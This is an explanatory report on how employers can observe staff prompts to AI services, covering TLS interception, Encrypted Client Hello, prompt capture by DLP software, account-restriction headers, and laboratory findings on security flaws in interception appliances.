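# What employers can see of employees' use of AI services, and what it costs in security and privacy

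## The path of a prompt and the places where an employer can look

Employers monitor AI use at work by collecting information about what their staff send to AI services such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. Their reasons include cost, productivity and legal record-keeping. The most pressing is leakage, when information the employer must protect, such as customer records, or wants to protect, such as source code, reaches an AI service that the employer has not approved to hold it.

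A prompt is anything a person sends to an AI service, including typed questions, pasted text, uploaded files, and files that a program reads and sends on the user's behalf. Ipsos (2026) polled American adults for the research group Epoch AI and found that 41% of recent AI users had uploaded a file, image or document for the service to analyse.

An employer can look for leakage on its own network, in the browser or elsewhere on the device, and in the AI provider's records. In any of these places, it can also run software that checks the content for sensitive material. How much the employer can see in each place depends on whether the prompt is readable there.

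### From the keyboard to the chat history

When a sales manager copies a customer list from a spreadsheet into a chatbot's web page to ask for a summary by region, the list is still plain text, meaning that no one needs a key to read it. It is in the spreadsheet, on the clipboard and in the page's text box. The browser can read it in the text box, as can the chatbot's page, any browser extension (a small add-on program) with permission to read that page, and any other software on the computer with sufficient privileges.

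What an employer can see therefore depends largely on who controls the device. A managed device is a computer or phone whose settings and software the employer controls. The employer can choose its browser, add extensions that the user cannot remove, and install monitoring programs. The employer normally cannot do any of this on the manager's own phone.

When the manager presses Enter, the browser encrypts the prompt before it leaves the laptop, using TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. TLS also lets the browser check that it has reached the right server. The server presents a certificate, a file that links its domain name to a cryptographic key and is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for such links. The browser follows the chain of signatures up to a root certificate and checks that it is in the root store, the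 list of certificates that the device trusts to vouch for others. The root store comes with the browser or the operating system. If the chain does not end there, the browser warns the user or refuses to connect. If it does, and the server proves that it holds the private half of its key, the browser and server agree on a shared secret and use it to encrypt everything that follows.

Whoever administers a device can add certificates to its root store. An employer can therefore put its own root certificate on its managed laptops, then decrypt their TLS traffic at a point between the laptop and the service, read it and encrypt it again. Vendors call this interception TLS or SSL inspection.

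Without interception, the company cannot read the text that passes through its Wi-Fi and firewall. It can still see metadata, the facts about a connection other than its content: which laptop connected, to which service, when, and how much it sent. The internet companies further along the route can see much the same metadata but are less able to tell which employee is involved. If the manager works from a café without the company's VPN (an encrypted link that routes traffic back through the office), the traffic does not pass through the company network.

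TLS encryption ends at the provider's servers, or at those of a delivery company that receives traffic for the provider. The prompt is decrypted there because the language model has to process what the manager wrote. The provider then normally saves both prompt and answer in the account's chat history. It may well encrypt that history on disk, but it holds the keys. A copy of the customer list is now stored outside the company.

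| Point on the path | Who can read the prompt in plain text | What the employer can learn there |
|---|---|---|
| Browser or app | The user, the page or app, extensions with permission | The prompt, if the employer controls the browser |
| Device | The operating system and software with high privileges | The prompt on a managed device, normally nothing on a private one |
| Company network | No one, unless the employer intercepts | Metadata, or the prompt as well with interception |
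| Internet | No one between the two ends of the connection | Nothing |
| Provider's servers | The provider | Nothing directly |
| Stored chat history | The provider and whoever can sign in to the account | Records of a company workspace, nothing from a personal account |

### Accounts and agents

The last row does not distinguish company workspaces from personal accounts. A company workspace is an AI account that the employer pays for and administers. A personal account belongs to the employee, whether or not the employee pays for it. Both can use the same web address and login page, so a firewall that records only the destination cannot tell them apart. Under a workspace contract, the employer decides who may join and often how long the provider keeps chats, and some providers give the employer records through a compliance API, an interface built for that purpose. For a personal account,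 the contract is between the provider and the employee, and the employer has no access to the chat history.

Employees do not appear to divide their work between personal and enterprise AI tools. *Employees Are Misusing AI tools at Work* (Paterson, 2026) drew on nearly two million minutes of AI use at work and found that people took largely the same tasks to whichever tool they had open. Business tasks took up 64% of the time they spent on personal tools at work, and 45.6% of their personal AI activity took place on enterprise tools. Paterson runs Harmonic Security, which has a commercial interest in the problem. The article later presents the 64% as the share of all business use that takes place on personal accounts, which does not follow from the original figure.

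An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, reading files and running commands. A developer might open a terminal (a window for typed commands) and ask a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent opens the files that seem relevant, sends their contents to the provider, receives an instruction, carries it out and sends back the result, perhaps dozens of times. Each message is a prompt, but the developer wrote only the first. Browser-based controls can't inspect these prompts because they don't pass through the browser.

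It is hard to tell how many people work this way. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) puts the share of knowledge workers who use AI agents at 68%, while in the Ipsos poll only 9% of AI users had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously. Okta, which sells software that controls access to company systems, surveyed knowledge workers, while Ipsos surveyed the general public and used a narrower definition. The difference in populations probably doesn't explain the whole gap. "Agent" is a loose term, and respondents may have had quite different products in mind.

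### What an employer may want to know

An employer may want to know whether anyone is using AI, who is using it and on which account, or what they sent, and the evidence differs for each. Metadata is usually enough to show that a laptop connected to a chatbot. The account name travels inside the encrypted connection, so the employer can learn it only from the device, by interception, or from the provider's records. The prompt is in plain text only at the ends of the path and at any point of interception.

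What an employer needs to know depends on its policy. A firm that has banned AI services outright can learn most of what it needs by seeing which services employees connect to, since any connection is a breach. Once the same firm buys a workspace from an AI service, permitted and forbidden traffic may go to the same website, so the firm needs to know which account was used.

To check the content of prompts, employers use data loss prevention (DLP) software, which scans outgoing material for sensitive information and logs, warns or blocks when it finds any. It may look for number patterns such as payment card numbers, for keywords, or for passages that match documents the company has registered. It can only check text it can read, and how reliably it detects sensitive information in AI prompts is a separate problem.

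### How common unapproved use is

Most figures on unapproved AI use come from companies that sell something to the employers who read them. The fullest recent survey is PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026). PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT incidents, paid Wakefield Research to survey 1,250 office staff in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia in April 2026, using email invitations and an online form. All worked outside IT and technology roles, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Although the title refers to all office professionals, the 66% is the share of people who had used AI for their work who had, at least once, used AI tools at work while believing that company policy did not allow it.

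Of those surveyed, 34% said they had put customer data into public AI tools, 31% financial information, and 31% confidential documents or strategies. The share for code or technical specifications was 23%, which is high for a sample that excludes technology staff. These figures are self-reported, and some employers may have permitted some of this use.

Half had used personal devices to complete work with AI. This can reduce coverage, the share of AI use that passes a given point of observation, because software on company laptops cannot detect a prompt typed on a private phone. Secrecy is a smaller factor than the headline suggests. Among those who had used AI for work, a third would hide it to avoid scrutiny from managers, and 39% would rather use AI quietly than risk a refusal. Employers do find out, though, and 48% of those who had broken the rules as they understood them had faced formal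 consequences such as a warning.

Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services, gives a lower estimate. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that the company surveyed 6,000 full-time employees at organisations with at least 1,000 workers, in twelve countries, in December 2025 and January 2026. Between one-fifth and one-third of them used AI outside the reach of the IT department, a practice the trade calls "shadow AI", according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. PagerDuty's 66% is not directly comparable, because PagerDuty asked whether people had ever broken the rules, while Lenovo asked how they work now.

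The Ipsos poll has the best sampling and no vendor behind it. Ipsos interviewed 2,021 American adults from its standing panel between 3 and 6 March 2026. It recruits the panel by drawing postal addresses at random, according to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026). Of the 373 respondents who had used AI for work in the previous week, 50% had used only a personal subscription or a service without a subscription, 33% a service that their employer paid for or provided, and 11% both. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about five points either way, or somewhat more after weighting. Using a personal account doesn't necessarily break an employer's rules, since many small firms have no policy.

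Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) uses security data rather than survey answers, drawn from almost a hundred contributing organisations and covering October 2024 to November 2025. On company devices, 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts, slightly down from a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of employees who regularly used AI on those devices, with or without permission, rose from 15% to 45%. Among 858,440 data loss prevention (DLP) events that involved generative AI tools, source code was the most common type of data, ahead of images. Verizon has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells network and security services, but machine records avoid the errors that embarrassment and forgetfulness cause in surveys. However, DLP counts only the data that it inspects and its rules recognise, and companies that run it are unlikely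 to be typical.

Together, these figures suggest that a large minority of office workers, and quite possibly a majority of those who use AI for their jobs, have sent work material to a service their employer does not administer. They do not measure how much of that material led to harm.

### Samsung, 2023

The best-known leak of this kind was at Samsung Electronics. In March 2023 the magazine *Economist Korea* reported that the company had recently let engineers in its semiconductor division use ChatGPT, and that staff had put confidential material into it three times within about three weeks. One engineer pasted source code from a faulty program to find a fix. Another pasted code for identifying defective equipment and asked for improvements. A third transcribed a meeting recording and had ChatGPT draft the minutes. Samsung responded by limiting the size of each prompt. In May 2023 Bloomberg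 reported that the company had banned generative AI tools on its own devices and internal networks because it worried that it could not easily retrieve or delete data on outside servers.

None of the three employees seems to have meant any harm, and Samsung had allowed the tool. Samsung also had no company ChatGPT workspace to offer them, because OpenAI did not launch its enterprise version until August of that year. Neither outlet showed that anyone outside OpenAI had obtained the material, but Samsung had lost control of it, and that loss is harder to put a price on than a theft.

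### Three test cases

Employers now have more options than Samsung had, and three situations bring out the differences between them.

In the workspace case, the sales manager pastes the customer list into the company workspace from a managed laptop. If the employer has approved the workspace for customer data, this is not leakage. The employer may still want a record of it, for instance because a contract with one of the customers restricts where the data may go.

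In the personal-account case, the manager uses the same laptop, browser, website and list, but has signed in with a private account, perhaps because it was already open. This is leakage, but on the network it looks almost exactly like permitted work.

In the agent case, a developer at a terminal asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent reads a dozen source files and sends them to its provider. The developer doesn't paste or choose the files, and may not know afterwards which ones the agent sent. Whether the files have leaked depends on whether the agent runs on the company's subscription or the developer's own, and on what the employer has approved.

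## What the company network sees, with and without decryption

A prompt sent from the office passes through equipment that the employer owns or rents before it reaches the internet. Even without decrypting the traffic, this equipment can record a good deal of metadata.

### What shows without decryption

Before the sales manager's browser can connect to chatgpt.com, it needs the site's IP address, the number that identifies its server on the internet. It gets this from a DNS resolver, which translates domain names into IP addresses. Many companies run their own resolver, whose log shows which device looked up which name, and when. The log is weak evidence of AI use, because a lookup shows only that some program on the laptop requested the address, not that anyone typed a prompt. Laptops also store the answers for a while, so twenty visits may leave a single line in the log. Browsers can also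 encrypt their lookups and send them to an outside resolver, which leaves no record on the company's resolver.

The browser next opens a TLS connection. Its first message, the ClientHello, lists the encryption methods the browser supports and names the site in a field called the Server Name Indication (SNI). The server needs this name to pick the right certificate, because one server often hosts many sites. The browser and server have not yet agreed on a key, so the browser sends the name in plain text and a firewall can read it.

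Filtering products rely heavily on the server name field. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) explains that under TLS 1.2, operators took the site's name from the server's certificate, which also crossed the network in plain text. TLS 1.3, the current version, encrypts the certificate, so operators turned to the server name. The server name does not always match the service behind it, so careful operators check it against DNS data, the certificate and the reputation of the IP address.

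The server name can suggest how someone is using a service. OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* lists separate server names for ChatGPT's Android, iOS and desktop apps. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* lists claude.ai, the chatbot's website, and api.anthropic.com, which programs use to call Claude models directly. A burst of connections to api.anthropic.com from a developer's laptop may well come from a coding agent.

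The server's IP address stays visible because routers need it to deliver the traffic, but it doesn't reliably identify the service when many sites share one address. The volume and timing of the traffic are visible too. A firewall can log that a laptop sent four megabytes to chatgpt.com just after two o'clock and received a few kilobytes back, which looks more like a file upload than a question. Researchers have inferred the topics of chats from the size and timing of the encrypted traffic.

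None of these signals identifies the account, so the workspace and personal-account cases still look alike. The developer's agent may stand out by its steady stream of requests, but the network log doesn't show whose subscription it runs on or which files it sent.

### Encrypted Client Hello

Even the server name may no longer be readable. In March 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet technical standards, issued an extension to TLS that hides it. Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026), in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, call the server name perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 leaves unencrypted.

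Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) lets the browser encrypt the server name in its first message, before it has exchanged any keys with the server. The site's operator publishes a public key in a DNS entry called an HTTPS record, which the browser fetches before it connects. The browser then prepares two hello messages. It encrypts the inner one, which contains the real server name, with the published key and places it inside the outer one, which carries a harmless name belonging to whoever runs the server. For sites behind Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for millions of websites, the outer name is cloudflare-ech.com. If the server can decrypt the inner message, it proceeds with that. If it cannot, it answers under the outer name, and the browser can try again with a newer key that the server supplies.

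A firewall on the path can tell that the laptop has connected to Cloudflare, but not to which of the sites that share the key. The IP address, volume and timing remain visible. The DNS lookup, which names the site, is also visible unless the browser encrypts it, so ECH hides little without encrypted DNS. Browsers that support ECH also add a dummy version of the field to ordinary connections, so the field's presence doesn't show that ECH is in use.

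ECH is common in browsers but rare on servers. *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, by Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, reports scans of the DNS records of 13.4 million domains between August 2024 and February 2025. By the end, 1.1 million of them (8.2%) offered ECH, and Cloudflare ran 99.99% of those. The paper also analyses Firefox usage data from April to September 2025. On a typical day, at least one Firefox user in five made an ECH connection, but there were only about 180 million such connections a day, compared with more than 60 billion that carried the dummy field (a ratio of roughly 0.3%).

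The figure was still about 0.3% a year later. *A Browser's Perspective* (Mansfeld and Inden, 2026), written by two employees of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reported it from Firefox data in July 2026, along with 1.4% for connections over HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol. The gap between 8% of domains and 0.3% of connections probably reflects which sites have ECH. Cloudflare turned it on by default for customers on its free plan, and those are mostly not the busiest sites.

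Neither team gives separate figures for AI services, so it is unclear how many visits to chatbots ECH hides today. The network may still be able to identify a service that adopts it. Hajda and colleagues loaded some 150,000 sites that offered ECH, and the first connection hid the site's name in 97% of cases. In 8.9% of cases, though, at least one request to the same domain, often to a subdomain beginning with "www", "cdn" or "api", went out without either ECH or encrypted DNS and revealed the domain. Adoption may also grow. The newsletter publisher Feisty Duck notes that OpenSSL, the encryption software on the vast majority of servers, gained ECH support only with version 4.0.

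### The dispute over company networks

Campling and colleagues argue the network operators' side in a working draft that is not an IETF standard. Two of them are from Broadcom, which sells network security products. They object that browser makers can turn on ECH without the device owner's knowledge, whereas people normally choose to use a VPN, but they do not oppose ECH itself. They also point to wholesale finance firms that may have to keep complete records of their communications, and to small businesses that cannot afford to manage every device.

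One argument against hiding server names is that a measure meant to protect users' privacy could expose them further. Many proxies use the server name to decide which connections to decrypt. If the name is hidden, a company that wants to keep its controls may end up decrypting more traffic than before.

In the ECH standard, Rescorla and colleagues acknowledge that some uses of the plain-text name will break, and suggest that companies disable ECH on managed devices by policy or intercept the traffic. Mozilla's *DisableEncryptedClientHello* documents such a setting for Firefox. Microsoft has one for Edge, which it describes as temporary and says it will replace with final controls. Ullrich (2026), in *Encrypted Client Hello*, points out that a network operator could also block the HTTPS records in DNS that carry the keys, though this would block QUIC, the faster transport under HTTP/3, as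 well. Ullrich, who heads research at the security training institute SANS, leaves it to each business to judge whether that is appropriate.

Some corporate security guidance differs from the operators' position. *2.22 Ensure 'Enable TLS Encrypted ClientHello' Is Enabled*, a Chrome configuration check from Tenable, which sells security auditing tools, recommends leaving ECH on because sending a site's name in plain text exposes which sites people visit.

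The operators' complaint looks weak for managed laptops, since the employer controls the browser and can usually control DNS. It is stronger for visitors' and employees' own devices on the office Wi-Fi, and for programs that include ECH but offer no way to turn it off. ECH is designed so that an outsider on the network cannot switch it off, and the employer is such an outsider on a device it does not manage. In these cases, an employer trying to detect leakage would lose the name of the service, but it could not see the account or the text even without ECH.

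### How interception works

To read the contents of the traffic, the company has to decrypt the connection. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot describe the options in *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (2020). Many company gateways, and some security programs on the device, end the TLS connection and create a new one, so they can read the plain text in between.

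To prepare, the employer or its proxy vendor first generates a root certificate and a matching private key, which the proxy holds. The IT department installs the certificate in the root store of every managed laptop, so that the laptops accept any certificate the proxy signs. The employer then routes web traffic through the proxy, which may be an appliance in the office or a service in the vendor's cloud. The employer can configure the laptops to send their traffic there, or have the network divert it without reconfiguring them.

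Suppose the sales manager now opens chatgpt.com. The proxy receives the browser's ClientHello in place of OpenAI's server. It reads the server name, opens its own TLS connection to the real chatgpt.com and checks the real certificate. It can also use that certificate to look up the site's category, and so decide whether to inspect the traffic or let it through untouched.

If the proxy inspects the traffic, it creates a new certificate for chatgpt.com on the spot, issued under the employer's root certificate rather than by a public certificate authority. The browser accepts it without a warning. Only someone who opened the certificate's details would see the employer or its vendor listed as the issuer.

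There are now two encrypted connections, one from the laptop to the proxy and one from the proxy to OpenAI, each with its own keys. When the manager presses Enter, the customer list arrives at the proxy, which decrypts it, runs whatever checks the employer has configured, encrypts it again and sends it on. ChatGPT's answer comes back the same way. The manager notices only a slight delay.

The proxy decrypts the whole connection, not just the prompt, so passwords and the cookies that keep people signed in also pass through it in plain text. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot warn that the usual methods give full access with little oversight, and researchers have proposed versions of TLS that would let a proxy read only part of the traffic. The browser no longer receives the service's real certificate, so it relies on the proxy to secure the connection to the service, and interception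 products have a record of flaws in doing this.

A company has more ways to read traffic to its own servers, because it runs the machine at the receiving end. Under TLS 1.2, it could often record its internal traffic and decrypt the copy later with a server's long-term key. TLS 1.3 disrupts that method by using a fresh key for each connection and discarding it afterwards. Special Publication 1800-37, a practice guide by Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), demonstrates ways to keep internal traffic readable. NIST's *Now Available*, the announcement of the final version, gives the guide's scope as application servers inside an organisation's own data centres. The guide does not cover employees' traffic to outside AI services, whose servers the employer does not run.

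### Prompt capture in one vendor's product

After a web request is decrypted, monitoring software still has to find the prompt in it. A chatbot's page exchanges data with its server in a format that the provider need not document and may change at any time, so the software's vendor has to work out where the prompt sits in each service's data.

Cloudflare, which sells a web gateway as well as relaying traffic for websites, explains its method in *Beyond the ban* (2025). The gateway compares each request with a map of known applications and the operations users can carry out in them. It may recognise the application as ChatGPT and the operation as "SendPrompt". It passes that result to the data loss prevention engine, which uses it to determine how to decode the data and where to look. The engine extracts the prompt, the answer and an identifier for the conversation. Because ChatGPT sends its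 answers in fragments as the model generates them, the engine also has to put the fragments together in order. With the conversation identifier, an investigator can retrieve the whole exchange rather than one message.

The engine also sorts prompts by topic, such as source code, customer data or passwords and access keys. The employer can write rules for these topics, for instance to let only the personnel department ask for staff data. At its launch in August 2025, the feature covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity. Traffic to unsupported tools still passes through the gateway, and the employer can decrypt it and scan it for sensitive data, but the feature does not extract the prompts.

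How much the employer stores depends on its settings. Cloudflare's *Logging options* describes three levels. The most limited keeps only the item that triggered a rule, masked by default, with 75 bytes of text on either side. The second keeps the full prompt and the answer. The third, for enterprise customers, sends a complete copy of the web request to storage of the customer's choice. A file uploaded without any typed text would not produce a prompt log.

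Cloudflare encrypts the first two kinds of log with the employer's public key, so only the holder of the private key can read the stored records. Cloudflare still inspects prompts in plain text on its own network, because the engine could not read them otherwise. Cloudflare does not encrypt the third kind of log in the employer's storage, which then holds another copy of the customer list that the employer was trying to keep from spreading.

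### Restricting the account

Employers that have bought a workspace often care less about the content of employees' chats than about which account they use. Several AI providers now let employers restrict accounts through an HTTP header, a labelled line sent with a web request but not shown on the page. The proxy adds a header listing the permitted workspaces to every request bound for the provider, and the provider's server refuses accounts outside those workspaces.

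The header travels inside the encrypted connection, so a proxy can add it only by intercepting the traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their controls require TLS inspection. Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes in Microsoft's documentation, lists the current headers for ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub and Google in *Configure Custom Headers* (2026). Google Cloud's *Control Network Access to Gemini Code Assist with User Domain Restrictions* gives another for Google's coding assistant.

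| Service | Header that the proxy adds | How it identifies permitted accounts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT-Allowed-Workspace-Id | Workspace ID |
| Claude | anthropic-allowed-org-ids | Organisation ID |
| GitHub, including Copilot | sec-GitHub-allowed-enterprise | Enterprise ID |
| Google consumer and Workspace services | X-GoogApps-Allowed-Domains | Company's domain names |
| Gemini Code Assist | X-GeminiCodeAssist-Allowed-Domains | Company's domain names |

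Microsoft has an equivalent for its own services, including Copilot, which the security company Trend Micro describes in its product documentation.

What the user sees depends on the service. ChatGPT hides workspaces that are not on the list, including personal ones, and shows an error only if the user has no permitted workspace left. Claude returns an error with the message that network policy restricts access. Google shows a page with the account the user tried and the domains for which the service is available.

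On an intercepted connection, this stops the sales manager who is still signed in privately from opening the private chat history or starting a new chat there. Whether it also blocks coding agents depends on the provider. Anthropic applies its header to the website, the desktop app, API keys (codes that programs use to identify themselves) and the tokens that programs receive when a user signs in. A developer whose coding agent runs on a private Claude subscription would be refused access from the office. OpenAI tells administrators to add its header only to requests for chatgpt.com, which leaves out programs that call its models at another address.

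Some of these schemes don't cover use without an account. People can use ChatGPT without signing in, which leaves no workspace to check, so OpenAI tells employers to separately block the web addresses that serve logged-out users. Google warns in *Block access to consumer accounts* that its header stops people signing in to its consumer services, apart from Search, but does not necessarily prevent anonymous use.

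Providers also handle a misconfigured header differently. OpenAI and Anthropic reject the request, so the mistake shows up at once. Gemini Code Assist turns the check off if the header contains no valid domain, so private accounts get through and the employer could go months without noticing.

Account restriction is less intrusive than prompt capture in that the employer need not store or scan what people write. But it still requires decryption, because the proxy has to open every request to add the header. Whether the employer also reads the rest depends on its configuration and policy. One exception is a policy, documented by Microsoft, that makes the Edge browser add Google's header before encryption, so no proxy has to open the connection.

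These headers also work only with providers that check for them. If a small AI service has no such check, the employer can allow or block the whole service but cannot allow its own account while blocking private ones. The headers also don't stop employees from sending the approved workspace material that the employer has not cleared for it.

### Where interception fails or is skipped

Some apps, including ChatGPT's desktop and mobile apps, reject the proxy's certificate because they use certificate pinning. A pinned app accepts only particular certificates for its server, whatever the device's root store contains. OpenAI explains that its app checks the certificate first against the trusted roots and then against its own list. On a managed device, the proxy's certificate passes the first check but fails the second. OpenAI lets companies add their certificates to the app's list on devices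 they manage. A company that cannot do so may block the apps altogether, but that also stops employees from using the company's own workspace through them.

Interception also fails where the server requires a certificate from the device, as in mutual TLS. The device proves its identity with a private key that never leaves it, so the proxy cannot impersonate the device to the server. Public chatbots do not ordinarily use mutual TLS, which matters more for connections between business systems.

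Cloudflare lists both among the things its gateway cannot decrypt, along with connections that use ECH, although Cloudflare itself is behind almost all ECH in use. Interception can still be possible with ECH. According to Rescorla and colleagues, a proxy that does not support ECH answers under the outer name, and if the device accepts the proxy's certificate for that name, the browser can retry without ECH. Otherwise the connection fails.

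In most of these cases the app stops working, and no data gets past the proxy unread. When staff complain, the administrator has to choose between blocking the app and exempting it from inspection. An exempted app works normally, but the company can again see only server names and traffic volumes.

Other gaps come from how vendors build their products. Cloudflare's gateway inspects only the standard web ports (numbered channels for different kinds of traffic) unless the administrator extends it to others. Microsoft's does not handle QUIC, the transport used by HTTP/3, which accounted for about 17% of page loads in Mansfeld and Inden's desktop Firefox data. Most websites fall back to the older transport when QUIC is unavailable, and Microsoft suggests a firewall rule to force this.

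Employers also choose not to inspect some traffic, partly because privacy and employment law in some countries limits what they may decrypt. Microsoft lets administrators write inspection rules by domain name or website category, and a company might use them to exempt its employees' banking and medical sites. Category rules work only if sites are categorized correctly. A chatbot inside a site exempted for another reason would also escape inspection.

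What the employer can see also depends on the device. A cloud proxy can cover more of a managed laptop's traffic outside the office than an appliance in the server room can, if the laptop runs software that sends its traffic to the proxy. But Microsoft's version requires a device that is joined to the company's directory, and any interception requires the root certificate on the device. A private phone on the office Wi-Fi has neither. If the proxy tried to intercept its traffic, the phone would show certificate errors, so the employer has to let the traffic through without decrypting it, block it, or ask the owner to install the certificate as a condition of using the network. Campling and colleagues expect some organisations to respond to ECH by requiring the certificate or barring private devices. When the phone uses its own mobile connection, its traffic does not cross the company network.

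## Security weaknesses measured in interception products

When a proxy intercepts the sales manager's connection to chatgpt.com, only the proxy can check that the server belongs to OpenAI. If it doesn't check properly, an attacker on the route between the office and OpenAI could pose as chatgpt.com and receive the customer list in plain text.

The browser also loses control over the encryption used to reach the service, because the proxy sends its own ClientHello and so decides which encryption methods to offer. A laptop can have a strong connection to the proxy while the proxy uses an obsolete method to connect to the service, and the user cannot tell. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, described this in *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, an alert of 16 March 2017. It warned that the browser can verify only its link to the proxy, and that interception products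 seldom pass certificate errors on to the user.

An interception proxy that checked certificates as strictly as a current browser and offered the same encryption would reduce the user's security only slightly. Several research teams have tested how closely real products meet this standard.

### Counting intercepted connections

Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, worked out how a website can detect interception. A browser sends its name and version in an HTTP header called the User-Agent. Its ClientHello also identifies it, because each browser offers its own selection of encryption methods and extensions. A proxy usually forwards the header unchanged but composes its own ClientHello. So when a website receives a header that names Chrome and a ClientHello that no version of Chrome would send, something has probably intercepted the connection.

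The team recorded the ClientHello messages of the main browsers across many versions and operating systems, and wrote rules for what each browser could produce. None of these browsers had ever supported the TLS extension Heartbeat, for example, so a ClientHello that offered it could not have come from one of them. Of the connections the team classed as intercepted, 82% offered it. The team also recorded the ClientHello messages of 104 interception products. Nearly all were distinctive, so the team could often identify the product too.

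They then applied the rules to 7.75 billion handshakes, the opening exchanges of TLS connections, at the server that Firefox contacts for updates, a group of shopping sites, and Cloudflare's network. To measure the effect on security, they graded each connection. A meant security equal to a modern browser's, B meant imperfect settings with no known attack, C meant the connection was open to a known attack, and F meant that an attacker who could tamper with the traffic could decrypt it. They compared each connection's grade with the grade that the browser named in the header would have received on its own.

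| Where | When | Connections intercepted | Of those, less secure | Of those, graded F | Of those, more secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | February 2016 | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Shopping sites | August–September 2015 | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Cloudflare, large US networks | May 2016 | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| Shopping sites, corporate middleboxes only | August–September 2015 | not given | 62.3% | 58.1% | 0.9% |

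The paper's introduction gives higher shares of weakened connections for the first three rows (97%, 32% and 54%). The table uses the lower figures from the paper's detailed results. Durumeric and colleagues also used these in their conference slides, so they are probably right.

If 10.9% of connections from large US networks to Cloudflare were intercepted, and 45.3% of those became less secure, then interception weakened the security of about 4.9% of all these connections. Using the introduction's 54% instead of 45.3% gives 5.9%. Interception made about 1.5% of all these connections more secure.

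The interception rates are less certain than they look. A proxy that copied the browser's ClientHello would have escaped detection, making the measured rate too low. Automated programs that pose as browsers make it too high, and Cloudflare's network attracts many of them. The raw rate there was 31%, and it fell to 10.9% after the researchers removed suspicious traffic and confined the analysis to large American networks that mainly serve ordinary users. They still warned that abuse might inflate the figure.

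Employers were also responsible for only part of the interception. Among the shopping-site connections where the team could identify the product, 58% passed through antivirus software on the user's own computer and 35% through a corporate proxy. If the unidentified products split the same way, corporate proxies handled roughly 2% of all connections to those sites. At the Firefox server, nearly half of the intercepted connections came from Android software that the researchers could not name, mostly on mobile phone networks. Interception at that server rose on weekdays, which the researchers took as a sign of company proxies.

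The table's last row is therefore the most relevant to employers, and it also shows the worst results. The researchers found these connections through headers that many corporate middleboxes add to web requests. The sample leaves out middleboxes that add no such header, so 58% is not an estimate for all corporate interception. In the Firefox data, interception had also made connections less secure on 24 of the 25 networks the researchers examined. These networks had high interception rates and a single dominant interception product, and most belonged to financial firms, government agencies and educational institutions.

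### Appliances in the laboratory

Between January and March 2016 the same team installed twelve corporate middleboxes, left them on their default settings and sent browser traffic through them to a test site. Eleven left connections open to known attacks. The twelfth, from Blue Coat, copied the browser's list of encryption methods.

Five of the eleven products received an F. Three failed because they did not check certificates properly, and one of these, Microsoft's gateway, did not check them at all. The other two offered export-grade ciphers, deliberately weak encryption methods left over from when US law restricted exports of strong ones.

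A proxy that doesn't check certificates puts an employee's prompts at more risk than one that accepts weak ciphers. Without that check, an attacker can impersonate any website, however well the site is run. A weak cipher does harm only if the website accepts it too, because both ends must support a cipher to use it. In 2015 about 37% of trusted web servers still accepted export-grade ciphers, but a large AI provider is unlikely to do so now.

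Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018), in *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*, tested certificate checking much more thoroughly. They connected a laptop to their own web server through each appliance and loaded the server with 32 faulty certificates in turn. One had expired, another had the wrong site name, and others came from an unknown issuer or had a signature that did not match. The researchers first confirmed that Firefox refused all 32, so any connection that opened through an appliance was the appliance's fault. Between July 2017 and March 2018 they tested 17 versions of 13 appliances, again on default settings.

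Four of the 13 appliances, from WebTitan, UserGate, Comodo and Endian, did not check certificates by default. Endian's started checking when the researchers changed a setting, but Comodo's still did not. UserGate's intercepted traffic as soon as it was installed, so everyone behind a new one was exposed from the start. A fifth, from Cacheguard, accepted self-signed certificates, which anyone can make for any site.

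Three appliances, from Trend Micro, McAfee and Cacheguard, came with a root certificate and private key that were the same in every copy. Anyone with a copy could therefore extract the key and use it to impersonate any website to the staff of every customer who had not replaced it. McAfee recommended replacing the key, but only in a comment inside the certificate, where few administrators would look. Cacheguard wrongly stated in its manual that each installation generated its own key.

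Eleven of the 13 products accepted certificates signed using MD5, an outdated method for condensing a document into a short fingerprint. Attackers can construct two certificates with the same MD5 fingerprint, so a signature on one is also valid for the other. Browsers had stopped accepting such signatures long before.

In several of these cases, the proxy also hid the weakness from the user. Four appliances accepted a site certificate with a 512-bit key, which an attacker could crack within hours, and then issued the browser a new certificate with a 2,048-bit key. A user who checked the certificate's details would have found nothing wrong. Most of them also gave the browser a TLS 1.2 connection even when the connection to the website used an older version.

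### Settings, fixes and older browsers

Both laboratory studies tested default settings, and vendors have objected that customers are supposed to change them. F5, which sells network equipment, replied to the US-CERT alert that its product avoids nearly all the risks when properly configured, and that security depends mostly on the customer's configuration. Palo Alto Networks (2017), a firewall maker, replied that the issue did not apply to its decryption because it does not alter the encryption settings that the browser and site negotiate. Neither study tested either company's products.

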